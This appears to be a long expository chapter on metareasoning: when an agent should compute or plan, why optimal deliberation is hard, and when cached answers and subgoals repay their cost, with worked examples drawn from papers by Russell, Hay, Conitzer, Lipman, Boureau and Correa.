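Russell and Wefald built the myopic rule into a program for the board game Othello. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, the classical method for searching game trees, and examined far fewer positions. Both programs scored positions in the same way. Russell's later version won six of eight games against an alpha-beta search to depth 6, examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, and the position counts leave out the work of deciding which positions to examine.

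### Stopping too early

Russell and Wefald called the single-step assumption "untenable in general", and the hallway shows why. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 points for each step it looks ahead. Simulating the walk alone never changes its choice, but simulating the door as well raises its average score by a third of a point, before subtracting 0.2 points for the two steps. Under the myopic rule, the first step has a value of −0.1, so the agent stops and misses a net gain of about 0.13 points.

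Hay and colleagues avoid this by treating the whole course of deliberation as one problem, a metalevel decision process. A state in this process is what the agent believes after the computations it has done so far, and an action is either another computation or the decision to stop. Each computation brings a small negative reward, its cost. Stopping brings max μᵢ(b) and ends the process. The best value from any belief is then

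V(b) = max of { max μᵢ(b), max over c of [Σ P(b′|b,c) V(b′) − cost(c)] }

This has the same form as the planner's equation for the hallway, with beliefs in place of rooms.

### Three options worked by hand

Hay and colleagues give an example small enough to solve completely. Option A is worth 1.5 or −1.5, option B is worth 1.75 or 0.25, and each option's two values are equally likely. Option C has a known value. One computation reveals A's exact value, and another reveals B's. There are nine possible states of belief: one at the start, four after a single computation and four after both.

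Suppose C is worth 0.75 and each computation subtracts 0.27 from the agent's payoff. (Hay and colleagues subtract 0.2.) On average A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, so an agent that does no computation takes B.

The agent solves the problem backwards. Suppose it has worked out B. If B is worth 1.75, nothing can beat it and the agent stops. If B is worth 0.25, the best option left is C at 0.75. Working out A would then give an even chance of finding 1.5, which raises the expected prize to 1.125. This gain of 0.375 exceeds the 0.27 deducted for the computation, so the agent should work out A.

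| Plan | Expected prize | Expected cost of thinking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B at once | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work out A, then choose | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Work out B, then choose | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Work out A, then B if A is bad | 1.38 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Work out B, then A if B is low | 1.44 | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| Work out both in every case | 1.44 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Neither computation is worth doing alone, because the gain from each is 0.25 and the deduction for doing it is 0.27. The myopic rule therefore takes B at once. But the agent does better by working out B and then, if necessary, A. It does the second computation only half the time, and in those cases it gains 0.375 instead of the 0.25 it would have gained at the start.

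The order in which the agent thinks about A and B also matters, and the best order depends on the value of C, the option that needs no thought. With the cost back at 0.2, if C is worth 0, the agent should start with A, which nets 1.05 against 1.01 for starting with B. If C is worth 1, it should start with B, which nets 1.20 against 1.14. Hay and colleagues conclude more generally that giving each computation a fixed priority, without regard to the other options, can't always produce the best order, so an agent can't generally rely on one stored number per option to decide how much thought each deserves.

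Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy computes whenever the myopic rule does, so the myopic rule can stop too early but never too late. They also prove that the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the table's example that limit is 0.44/0.27, or about 1.6, and the best plan uses 1.5 on average.

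On a particular occasion, though, an optimal agent can use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose one option is worth 0.5 for certain and the other succeeds with a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3. The agent can simulate the uncertain option, with each simulation ending in success or failure. After one success and one failure, its beliefs are the same as at the start. If simulating was worthwhile then, it is still worthwhile, because the agent can't recover the computation it has already used. Results can keep balancing out like this for any length of time, though long runs are exponentially rare.

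### Approximating the best way to think

The "blinkered" policy improves on the myopic rule by letting the agent consider any number of computations, provided they all concern the same option. In simulated choices among 25 options, it did better than every other rule Hay and colleagues tried. The myopic rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. But the blinkered policy would also fail in the three-option example, because the two computations that are worth doing together concern different options.

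Hay and colleagues also tested a simplified value-of-information rule in the board game Go. Go programs of the time often used a method called UCT to choose which moves to simulate. UCT comes from the theory of gambling machines, where every trial on a bad machine loses money. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT avoids unpromising moves more than it should. The theory behind it also doesn't specify when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues used their own rule to choose the first move of each simulated game and kept UCT for the rest. The modified program won up to 64% of its games against the original on a small board.

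Frederick Callaway and colleagues had the agent learn how to value computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) starts from the same metalevel decision process. The true value of a computation is usually out of reach, but it lies between two quantities that are easier to estimate. Before costs, it can't be lower than the myopic benefit, since the agent can always stop after one step, and it can't be higher than the benefit of knowing everything. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, give the resulting formula:

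VOC ≈ w₁·VOI₁ + w₂·VPI + w₃·VPI_sub − w₄·cost

VOI₁ is the myopic benefit, VPI is the benefit of perfect information about everything, and VPI_sub is the benefit of perfect information about only what the computation concerns. The first three weights are at least 0 and add up to 1, while w₄ is at least 1. An optimisation program searches for the weights that give the highest return after subtracting the cost of thinking.

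In the three-option example, VOI₁ is 0.25 for both A and B, and VPI is 0.44. With weights of 0.8 on VOI₁, 0.2 on VPI and 1 on cost, either computation scores 0.29 − 0.27 = 0.02, so the agent starts thinking, whereas the myopic rule would stop. But the formula gives A and B the same score, and an agent that happens to start with A ends up with 0.98, less than it would have got without thinking.

Callaway and colleagues used the framework to model how people plan. In their Mouselab-MDP task, described by Consul and colleagues, a participant sees a map whose locations hide gains and losses, pays a fee for each location they click to uncover, and then follows a path to the edge of the map. Each click stands for one step of planning. In the matching metalevel process, a belief is a set of probability distributions over the hidden rewards, and stopping means taking the path with the highest expected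 total. A 2022 model by Callaway and colleagues treats mental simulation as a metalevel process of the same kind. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, point out that a simulated step in this model is valuable both for its immediate effect and for the later steps it makes possible. The myopic rule leaves out the value of those later steps.

The running time of the learned-weights method grows exponentially with the number of locations. Consul and colleagues report that earlier work had handled plans of up to six steps, with two options at each step and only two possible rewards. They got further by splitting the problem in two, so that the agent first chooses a destination based only on its value and then plans a path to it. People who learned the resulting strategies did better on problems that needed planning up to eight steps ahead. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments*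 (2024) notes that most of the recent work, including the 2022 model, still relies on greedy or approximate solutions or on small sets of states, and offers methods for larger sets.

### Why exact answers are hard to find

Better algorithms are unlikely to eliminate the need for approximation. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that several simple versions of the problem are NP-hard. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

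The simplest version of the problem has no uncertainty. A newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it should split them between two of the cities, saving 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, saving 4. Dividing the time among many such problems is at least as hard as choosing the most valuable load for a bag of limited capacity. An efficient method exists if each extra hour saves less than the one before. But algorithms often have a set-up phase that brings no improvement, like the first step of search in the hallway.

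Uncertainty about the options makes the problem hard in another way. A robot can dig at one of several sites but has time to test only some of them. Choosing which site to test first is NP-hard, even if one test reveals a site's value and only three values are possible. The difficulty comes from the number of sites, because evaluating any one of them is trivial.

Conitzer and Sandholm consider their result about identifying a situation the most significant. Suppose a robot faces a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2 and jumping a hole is worth 1. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it walks away, which is worth 0, unless it is certain what the gap is. If the gap is a staircase, checking whether it is inside a building reveals this half the time. The robot can also drop something and listen, or check whether it can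 walk around the gap, but each of these rules out at most one possibility.

If the robot has time for one test, it should check for a building, a test worth 1/3. If it has time for two, it should first drop something and listen, although that test is worth nothing alone. If it hears a sound, it checks for a building. If it hears nothing, it tries to walk around the gap. This plan is worth 5/12, while starting with the building check is worth only 1/3. In general, finding the best plan of this kind is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

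These proofs concern worst cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm do not present them as an argument against metareasoning. The proofs also assume a fixed time budget, so they do not cover problems like those of Hay and colleagues, in which each computation reduces the agent's payoff. Some of those problems are easy. Suppose an agent uses simulations that succeed or fail to compare one uncertain option with a sure one, and every success rate is equally likely beforehand. If each simulation reduces the payoff by k, the optimal policy runs at most 1/(4k) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when k is 0.01.

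*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that, for one common class of planning problems, optimal metareasoning takes only polynomial time but is appreciably harder than the planning it is supposed to control. It may therefore be useless in practice even though it is efficient in theory.

### A few ready-made ways of thinking

An agent can make the problem smaller by choosing among a few fixed procedures instead of among all possible sequences of computations. Smitha Milli, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, asked how many such procedures an agent should have. They studied single choices between two alternatives and planning over several steps. The best number depended on how much the agent's problems varied and on how much computation it took to choose between procedures. When two procedures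 were best, one was fast but error-prone and the other was slow but accurate.

For example, suppose an agent's problems need 1, 9 or 10 units of thought, equally often. The agent loses 1 point for each unit it uses and 20 points if it thinks too little. With a single procedure, it does best to think for 10 units every time. With procedures of 1 and 10 units, it uses 7 units on average, and adding a third procedure of 9 units lowers the average only to 6.67. If each extra procedure takes another 0.5 points off every choice, the average loss is 10 points with one procedure, 7.5 with two and 7.67 with three, so two are best. If each takes off 4 points, one procedure is best. If the problems instead need only 9 or 10 units, equally often, a second procedure gives no net gain even at 0.5 points.

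The result gives a reason for an agent to have something like a habit system alongside a planner, without appealing to how brains evolved. It doesn't show that the fast procedure has to look up cached values, since a rule of thumb or a very short search would also be fast and prone to error.

### What to keep

The basic theory assigns a value to computations but does not settle what the agent should store afterwards. Hay and colleagues assume that the agent discards its simulations once it has acted. Successful Go programs reuse them when the game reaches a position they covered, so a simulation can be worth more than its effect on the current move. Hay and colleagues write that accounting for this extra value would take "a nontrivial extension" of the theory. Their Go program stopped early when more simulation was worth little and saved the remaining simulations for later moves.

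An agent can store knowledge in several forms. Russell (1989), in *Execution Architectures and Compilation*, describes a range from fully declarative knowledge, such as facts about the world, to fully compiled knowledge, which an agent can act on directly. Compilation turns one form into another that runs faster and produces roughly the same behaviour. According to Furcy (1999), a student's summary of Russell and Wefald's 1991 book, the most compiled agents match what they perceive directly to rules for action. Russell and Wefald argue in the book that an agent making the best use of limited computation should combine all the forms. Such an agent can follow a rough rule by default and override it if time permits. Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz (1989), in *The Compilation of Decision Models*, likewise compile decision models into rules that link situations to actions.

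In the hallway, the rule "fetch the key unless the sign is green" earns 3.33 points a day, as much as the planner, without any search or stored value for the key. An agent with little computing time therefore has reason to store a result, but that result need not be the value of a means such as the key.

One argument for storing values is that, to decide whether to think, an agent needs to estimate how good its best option is and how much its estimates of the others might change with more thought. A bare rule supplies neither. In *Planning Using Multiple Execution Architectures* (Ogasawara and Russell, 1993), an underwater vehicle compares the value of planning with the utility of carrying out its current default plan, so it needs a utility for that plan. But an agent could make such an estimate from the prize and the effort of the walk, with no separate value for the key.

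An agent could also store a policy for when to think, without storing any values. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines a metalevel policy as a mapping from beliefs to computations. In the hallway, this policy might be "look two steps ahead if the sign shows an unfamiliar colour, and otherwise follow the rule".

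## The regress in deciding whether to deliberate

The formula for the value of a computation leaves out the effort of estimating that value. Suppose planning in the hallway takes effort equivalent to 0.5 points. The agent should plan only if it expects to gain more than that, but estimating the gain also takes effort, perhaps 0.05 points. The agent should therefore first decide whether the estimate is worth that effort, and that decision takes effort too.

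The statistician Leonard Savage raised a version of this problem in 1967. Under standard decision theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π ought to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Economists later tried to account for this by assuming that people choose the best decision procedure given the effort each one takes. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, objects that if people choose actions imperfectly because doing better takes effort, they should choose procedures imperfectly for the same reason. People do stop somewhere, and Lin (2014) sees the problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop there.

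### Levels that never settle

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that a theory of intelligent action is absurd if every act of planning needs an earlier act of planning. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite regress is harmless if every level above a certain point gives the same answer. He uses a simplified version of a model he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988 to test whether this happens.

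Let e be the state of the world, d a decision and U(e,d) its payoff. A first-level rule r₁ assigns a decision to every state, and the best such rule picks the d with the highest U(e,d). Using a rule has a cost, C₁(e,r₁). At the second level, the agent therefore chooses, for each state, the rule that maximises

U(e, r₁(e)) − C₁(e, r₁)

This calculation also uses resources, which enter only at the third level, and so on, so the calculation at each level omits the resources it uses. For example, a firm might pay programmers to calculate its best output, leave their wages out of the calculation, and find that a different output is best once it includes them.

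Mongin then assumes that a rule costs more if it contains more distinct decisions. The best first-level rule in the hallway is "fetch the key on red and blue mornings, stay on green ones", which contains two. On a red or blue morning, the rule "always fetch" leads to the same action at a lower cost, and on a green morning "always stay" does. The best second-level rule is therefore to use "always fetch" on red and blue mornings and "always stay" on green ones. This rule also has two results, so a simpler one beats it at the third level. Under Mongin's assumption, the levels settle only if the same decision is best in every state.

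This example is weaker than it seems, because the agent fetches the key on the same mornings at every level and only its rules change. The saving is also suspicious, because the agent can't pick "always fetch" on a red morning unless it already knows that fetching is best then. With other costs the behaviour can change too, as it does for the firm. Mongin acknowledges that his conclusions depend on the assumptions, and that the regress would look quite different if today's conditions did not affect the costs at every level at once. He offers an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and thinks it succeeds if the burden of proof falls on those who hold that optimising is always rational.

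Mongin argues that some methods of deciding avoid the regress, so a defender of optimisation cannot dismiss it as a problem for every method. His example is an agent that optimises up to some level n and then, at every higher level, accepts the recommendation from the level below, so the recommendation stays the same above level n. He concedes that such a routine may be grossly inefficient.

### A complete list of options

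Lipman defends the assumption that limited agents optimise. In his example, an agent can take $100 or an option that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent has all the information it needs to work out the answer, but doesn't yet know it. Lipman treats this as ordinary uncertainty between two worlds, even though one of them is logically impossible, and computation as a way to rule worlds out.

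Besides choosing between the two payments, the agent can now try to compute the answer, but it may not know how hard that will be. It could buy a book of algorithms to find out, but it may then be unsure about the book. Lipman asks whether this list of options is ever complete. He looks for a set of options D and a set of possible worlds S such that D contains every feasible way of reducing the uncertainty in S, and S covers all the agent's uncertainty about the options in D.

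Adding infinitely many levels, one after another, is generally not enough. A procedure could investigate the actions, then the procedures for choosing actions, then the procedures for choosing those procedures, and so on through every level. Such a procedure belongs to no single level, but it becomes possible once all the levels exist. Lipman therefore continues the construction past the first infinity, using the transfinite numbers of set theory, and proves that it eventually reaches a complete set. The proof requires a limit on how much of the agent's uncertainty one computation can draw on. Without that limit, there are always more possible computations than the set of worlds can describe.

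The economist carries out this construction, and the agent never has to think through the levels. It takes the option in D that it perceives as best. Lipman concludes that an economist can assume, without inconsistency, that an agent with limited rationality uses the "optimal" procedure.

This consistency comes from a weak notion of "optimal". Lipman allows that the agent's perceptions may be badly wrong. His proof doesn't show how to find the complete set, and his model doesn't explain where the initial perceptions come from. If the agent in the hallway wrongly believes that planning takes 100 points' worth of effort, never planning is optimal for it in Lipman's sense. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent's thinking is worthwhile, which is what the value of computation is meant to measure.

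### A cheap rule at the top

Economists who model thinking as a use of limited resources have usually counted the resources used in thinking but ignored those used in deciding how much to think. How good this approximation is depends on how resource use changes from one level of deciding to the next. Suppose planning lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 points, and checking whether a step is worth doing lowers it by a tenth as much as the step itself. The first check then lowers the reward by 0.05 points, a check on that check by 0.005, and infinitely many levels of checking by less than 0.06 in total. If the first check is accurate, an agent that always makes it, without considering whether to, loses at most 0.05 points compared with one that knows when to skip it.

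Each level may also require more computation than the one below it. As the last section described, for one common class of planning problems, finding the optimal way to control planning is harder than the planning itself. An agent can still decide whether to plan with little computation if it uses a crude check, as in the 2011 model of Keramati and colleagues, and accepts some errors.

A cheap rule needs cheap inputs. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, suggest that the brain uses two rough quantities that it can learn from experience:

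net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

"Control" here means careful choice, such as planning, instead of a default response. The average reward measures how much reward the agent gives up for each unit of time it spends, as in the 2011 model. Controllability measures how much the agent's actions matter, for example by the difference in value between the best action and a random one.

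In the hallway, the best action beats a random one by 3.5 points on a red morning, 1.5 on a blue one and 0.5 on a green one, for an average of about 1.8. Planning improves on the agent's habit by only 0.33, because the habit is already much better than a random choice. Controllability therefore overstates the benefit of planning for an agent with good habits. Boureau and colleagues present controllability as a rough starting guide, which an agent might refine with quantities suited to the situation. They also note that the average reward measures the value of time as a whole, so it doesn't directly determine how much working memory or attention to give a task.

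### Learning how much to plan

An agent can also learn a metalevel policy for when to think, and spread the effort of learning it over many later choices. If the agent gives up 30 points to learn such a policy and then saves 0.2 points a day by using it, it breaks even after 150 days. The agent doesn't have to calculate beforehand that the learning will be worthwhile, since evolution or trial and error can produce the policy. Boureau and colleagues suggest that reflexes and habits may themselves result from optimisation at a higher level, with evolution producing reflexes and days or weeks of learning producing habits.

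*What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (He and Lieder, 2023) studies how people learn such policies by reanalysing two experiments with the Mouselab-MDP game, where each paid click stands for a step of planning. In one experiment, the rewards favoured looking at the farthest locations, looking at the nearest ones, or starting near and following the most promising path, depending on the version of the game. Players gradually learned the strategy that suited their version. In the other experiment, four groups faced different costs and benefits of planning, and players learned to adjust how many clicks they made.

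To find out how the players learned, He and Lieder fitted 86 models to the clicks of 382 participants. Each model describes a planning strategy by weights on 56 features, such as a tendency to abandon paths that look bad. In one family of models, players learn to predict the value of each possible click. In another, called REINFORCE, they shift the weights after each round without predicting values, so that the clicks they made become more likely if the round went well after subtracting the fees. In a third, planning strategies are habits that grow stronger with repetition, and in the fourth, players don't learn.

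| Family of models | Share of all 382 participants it fits best | Share of the 224 whose planning changed |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 41% | 47% |
| No learning | 34% | 25% |
| Learned value of each click | 20% | 21% |
| Habits of planning | 6% | 7% |

If the REINFORCE models are right, many people decide how much to plan without storing a value for planning, just as an agent can fetch the key each morning without storing a value for the key. The evidence for this is moderate. Among people whose planning changed, models without learning still gave the best fit for a quarter, and the most successful learning model accounted for only about 11%.

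The experiments show that people plan less when planning becomes more expensive and more when it becomes more useful, but that alone doesn't establish that they plan the best amount. The game makes learning easy, because players see the fee for every click and soon find out what their path earned. In daily life, people rarely learn what they lost by thinking or what they would have gained by thinking longer. Repetition helps only if similar problems recur, since an agent can't settle on the right amount of thought if that amount differs every time.

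### When the stored value of planning is out of date

The agent might instead store an estimate of how much it gains by planning in each kind of situation. Each time it plans in the hallway, it works out how much better the planned action is than its habit of fetching the key, and moves the stored gain a tenth of the way towards that number. Planning changes the action only on green mornings, when it saves 1 point, so the stored gain averages about 0.33. If planning uses up 0.5 points, the agent is right to follow its habit, which earns 3 points a day.

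Now someone empties the red room and tells the agent. Its model of the rooms is immediately correct, and planning would save 3 points on red mornings and 1 on green ones, an average of 1.33. But the agent updates the stored gain only when it plans, so the stored gain is still 0.33. Since this is less than 0.5, the agent doesn't plan, and it keeps fetching the key and losing a third of a point a day.

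Experience eventually changes the habit but not the stored gain. If the agent's cached values also move a tenth of the way after each day, the value of fetching falls below zero after about 38 days. The agent then stays in the hallway every morning and earns nothing. By planning, it could fetch the key on blue mornings only and earn 0.5 points a day after subtracting the points lost to planning. It never learns this because it no longer plans or leaves the hallway.

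The opposite error, planning when it gains nothing, corrects itself. Suppose the agent loses only 0.2 points each time it plans, so it plans every morning, and someone raises the prize in the green room from 2 to 10. Fetching the key is now the best choice every day, so planning gains nothing. Each time the agent plans, it finds no gain and lowers the stored gain by a tenth. After five days the stored gain is below 0.2 and the agent stops planning, having lost 1 point to unnecessary planning.

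This difference matters even if the rooms never change. When planning carries a penalty of 0.2 and gains 0.33 on average, the agent should plan every day. But five mornings in a row without a green sign, which happens 13% of the time, lower the stored gain from 0.33 to below 0.2, and the agent then stops planning for good. A long enough run of such mornings will eventually come, so an agent that learns the value of planning only by planning will end up planning too little.

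Boureau and colleagues describe a similar pattern in learned helplessness, in which animals that have received inescapable electric shocks may later accept shocks they could escape. On this account, experience in one setting lowers the estimated benefit of control, and the low estimate carries over to settings where control would help. An animal that no longer tries to escape gets little evidence that it could. Boureau and colleagues also point out that an agent may reverse its preference between two options because its estimate of the cost of thinking has changed, even if the true cost is the same.

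One remedy is to plan occasionally even when the stored gain is low. If planning takes 0.5 points, an agent that plans one morning in five loses about 0.03 points a day while the rooms stay as they were. After the red room is emptied, planning once on a red morning raises the stored gain from 0.33 to 0.6, and the agent starts planning again. This happens after about 15 days on average, well before the habit has faded. The agent could also plan after any surprising outcome, such as finding a room empty, but this would not help once it has stopped leaving the hallway.

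The best rate of checking depends on how often the rooms change and how much is at stake when they do. The agent would have to estimate both, so the regress returns in a milder form. A poorly chosen rate does less harm than a wrong stored gain that the agent never rechecks.

### What the regress rules out

An agent can't work out the best amount of thinking for each choice while also accounting for the thinking this takes. The optimal policies of Hay and colleagues don't fully account for it either, because their calculations include a penalty for each computation the agent performs but not for finding the policy. These policies are still useful for judging agents from outside. An observer can take an agent's total reward, subtract a penalty for all its thinking at any level, and compare the result with another agent's, without requiring the agent to have justified its method first.

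In the hallway, with planning at 0.5, the comparison comes out as follows:

| Agent | Points a day, original rooms | Points a day in the long run, red room empty |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its habit and never plans | 3.00 | 0 |
| Plans every morning | 2.83 | 0.50 |
| Follows its habit, plans one morning in five, and plans daily if the stored gain exceeds 0.5 | about 2.97 | about 0.5 |

In the original rooms, the agent that checks does slightly worse than the habitual agent, and after the change it takes a couple of weeks to catch up with the planner. It comes close to the best of the three in each situation without calculating whether its checks are worthwhile.

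The regress therefore limits, but does not refute, the claim that agents think optimally. An agent can make nearly the best use of its computation over a range of situations if its rule for when to think takes little computation, the situations recur often enough to make the learning worthwhile, and it keeps testing its stored estimates. When these conditions fail, it can think too little for a long time, even if it is able to plan well.

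## When a stored answer repays its cost: subgoals that recur

An agent spends effort storing the result of its thinking, then saves some planning each time it reuses that result. Sometimes the result no longer fits the problem. Whether storing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the agent will reuse the result and on what each use saves and risks.

### The break-even point

Suppose planning afresh costs c, building the store costs B, and looking up the answer is free. On each use there is a probability p that the stored answer is wrong, and a wrong answer loses L. Over N uses, planning afresh costs Nc and the store costs B + NpL, so storing pays when

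Nc > B + NpL, that is, when N > B/(c − pL)

The second form applies only if c is greater than pL. Otherwise the agent loses more through errors than it saves in planning, and each further use adds to the loss.

Suppose a courier drives to the same address every day. Planning the route each morning takes effort worth 5 points and includes a check for road closures. Preparing a route to memorise takes 40 points of effort once, but on 2% of days a road on that route is closed, and the courier loses 100 points by finding out too late. Each use of the memorised route therefore saves 5 points and loses 2 on average, a net gain of 3. It takes 14 uses to recover the 40 points spent on preparation. If a closed road loses the courier 300 points instead, the average loss per use is 6, and memorising the route is never worthwhile.

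| Loss from a wrong use | Average gain per use | Storing pays from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9th use |
| 100 | 3 | 14th use |
| 200 | 1 | 41st use |
| 240 | 0.2 | 201st use |
| 300 | −1 | never |

Near the limit, a small error in p reverses the decision. At a loss of 240, the stored route is eventually worth keeping if roads close on 2% of days, but never if they close on 2.1%.

A check that takes little effort can make a stored answer worthwhile when it otherwise never would be. Suppose the courier can spend 1 point listening to a traffic report that includes three in four closures, and plans afresh whenever the report includes one. With a loss of 300, the courier then gives up an average of about 2.6 points a day, compared with 5 for planning every time, and memorising the route becomes worthwhile from the 17th use.

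The courier also has to memorise a new route if the town changes. If roadworks make the memorised route useless after every ten trips, each version saves 30 points but takes 40 to memorise.

The agent seldom knows N in advance. Without a forecast, it can plan afresh until the savings it has missed about equal the points needed to build the stored answer, and then build it. This courier would plan for 13 days, miss 39 points of savings, and then spend 40 points on building. It would never spend more than about twice as many points as someone who knew N.

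### Subgoals that many tasks share

Now suppose the courier delivers to three addresses in turn, one a day, all on the far side of the same bridge. Over 30 days, each address comes up ten times. Memorising a complete route to one address gains 10 × 3 = 30 points but takes 40, so memorising all three loses 30 points. The courier uses the route to the bridge every day. If it accounts for 4 of the 5 points of planning, memorising it gains 2 points a day after allowing for closures, or 60 over the month. Subtracting the 40 points it takes to memorise leaves the courier 20 points ahead. With thirty addresses instead of three, the courier would use each complete route only once but would still use the route to the bridge 30 times.

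Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) generalize this idea in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*. They define the best set of subtasks as the one that makes the solutions to a collection of tasks easiest to find. Their agent represents each subtask as an "option", which consists of the states where it can start, a policy and a rule for when to stop. An option doesn't need a stored value for the state where it ends.

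The measure is based on counting the policies an agent would have to try. Suppose there are four junctions between the depot and the bridge, with three roads to choose from at each. An agent without subtasks has 3⁴ = 81 possible routes to consider for every new delivery. An agent with a subtask for reaching the bridge has to find the right route only once. On each delivery after that, it chooses at the depot among four options, the three roads and the subtask.

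| Deliveries across the bridge | Combinations without the subtask | Combinations with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 324 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 1,296 |
| 3 | 531,441 | 5,184 |

For a single delivery the subtask makes the search four times larger, and from the second delivery it makes the search smaller. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums and gives the break-even condition again,

N log 81 > log 81 + N log 4

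where log 81 is both the cost of planning afresh and the cost of building, and log 4 is the cost of a look-up.

A badly chosen subtask does harm because looking it up takes extra computation. On a delivery that doesn't cross the bridge, the extra choice at the depot raises the number of combinations from 81 to 108. Solway and colleagues showed the effect in a simulated grid of four rooms joined by doorways. Compared with an agent that had no ready-made routines, an agent with routines for reaching the doorways learned the shortest path to a goal much faster, and an agent with routines for reaching the corners learned it much more slowly.

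In a test of whether people pick the useful subgoals, 40 participants learned the layout of a virtual town with ten locations. They never saw a map, but practised naming each location's three neighbours for 40 to 55 minutes. They then chose a site for a bus stop that they could jump to during later deliveries. Two locations in the middle linked the two halves of the town. After a correction for chance, participants gave these two as their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others.

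The bus stop prompted participants to look for a useful waypoint, so the later experiments left it out. Ten participants made deliveries in a town of 19 locations with one location at the bottleneck. When Solway and colleagues asked them to name any place on the shortest route between two points, they tended to name the bottleneck first. Another 21 judged whether a given place lay on the shortest route, and they were faster when it was the bottleneck. In the last experiment, 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move pieces between three posts, with rules about which piece may sit on which. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one of which crossed fewer boundaries between the puzzle's natural regions. Seventeen participants mostly chose the solution with fewer crossings, and seven mostly chose the other.

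The samples are small, and fewer than half of the participants in the last experiment showed the predicted preference. Each town also had one obvious bottleneck, which means that many theories predict the same choices. For example, *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* describes a different model in which the simulated planner also considers the bottleneck first.

### Subgoals that make planning cheaper

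Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, put the cost of planning directly into the choice of subgoals. In their model an agent keeps one set of subgoals for every trip it might make in a town. Going from place s to subgoal z has the reward

R(s,z) = −E[steps in the route + time spent searching for it]

and the agent picks the chain of subgoals with the best total:

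V(s) = max over z of [R(s,z) + V(z)]

The value of a set of subgoals is the average of V over all the trips. Suppose the direct route from work to the post office takes 10 steps and 60 units of search, for a total of −70. Going through a café takes 12 steps, but each half of the trip needs only 15 units of search, for a total of −42. The agent does better going through the café.

This agent remembers which places make good subgoals but stores no routes or values, and it plans the route to a subgoal afresh each time. How much a subgoal helps depends on how the agent searches. In a simple grid, aiming for the midpoint shortened a systematic search but lengthened a random walk, because a random walk often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint.

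Correa and colleagues point out that finding the best subgoals in this model by trying every possibility takes more computation than solving the task. An agent can therefore recover that computation only over many tasks, or by using a method that needs less of it. They suggest betweenness centrality, which measures how often a place lies on the shortest paths between all pairs of places. This is close to counting N in the break-even condition. An agent could estimate it with little computation by remembering which places its past routes went through.

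They compared these accounts on all 11,117 possible maps of eight connected places, then tested people on 30 maps. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 navigated well enough to include. Each made 30 trips between places with no direct link, mixed with short trips so that the most useful places would not also be the most visited. They then answered ten questions about which place they would set as a subgoal, ten about a place they would visit along the way, and one about where they would put a teleporter. The table shows how much each account improved on random guessing, as a chi-squared statistic, where higher is better.

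| What predicts the chosen place | Subgoal | Place along the way | Teleporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, with systematic search to increasing depths | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Ease of finding solutions, the 2014 measure | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| How often the participant had visited the place | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Planning cost, with a random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

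Planning cost predicted the answers better than the 2014 measure and the model in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*. Those two models may have been at a disadvantage, however, because they divide a map into regions, and Correa and colleagues had to decide how to turn regions into single subgoals. Betweenness centrality predicted the answers best, so people may track how many routes pass through a place without estimating how much planning it saves.

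The answers are also weaker evidence about behaviour than the large statistics suggest. When several routes were equally short, the one a participant took passed through the place they later named as a subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among those routes. The game had also told participants that setting subgoals might help, so its results can't show how often people use subgoals unprompted.

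### Choosing the goal by habit

An agent can also store the values of goals and plan the actions that reach them. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, tested whether people do this and found that people's past rewards influenced which goal states they selected.

In the hallway, such an agent would store a value for each room and plan its route each morning. If someone moved the key to another hook, the agent would plan a new route at once. If someone emptied the red room and told the agent, it would still plan an efficient route there, because the room's stored value would not have changed. Storing the values saves the effort of comparing goals, which can be large when there are many, and planning the route lets the agent adapt to the part that changes most often.

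This mechanism predicts that past reward influences which goal an agent chooses, but past reward would also influence a planner that learns from experience how much reward each goal yields. To tell the two apart, an experiment needs rewards that carry no information about the goal. If an agent sets out for the blue room, ends up somewhere else by accident and finds a prize there, a planner would have no reason to value the blue room more, but an agent that credits the goal it had chosen would head for the blue room more often.

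### Positions that suit many goals

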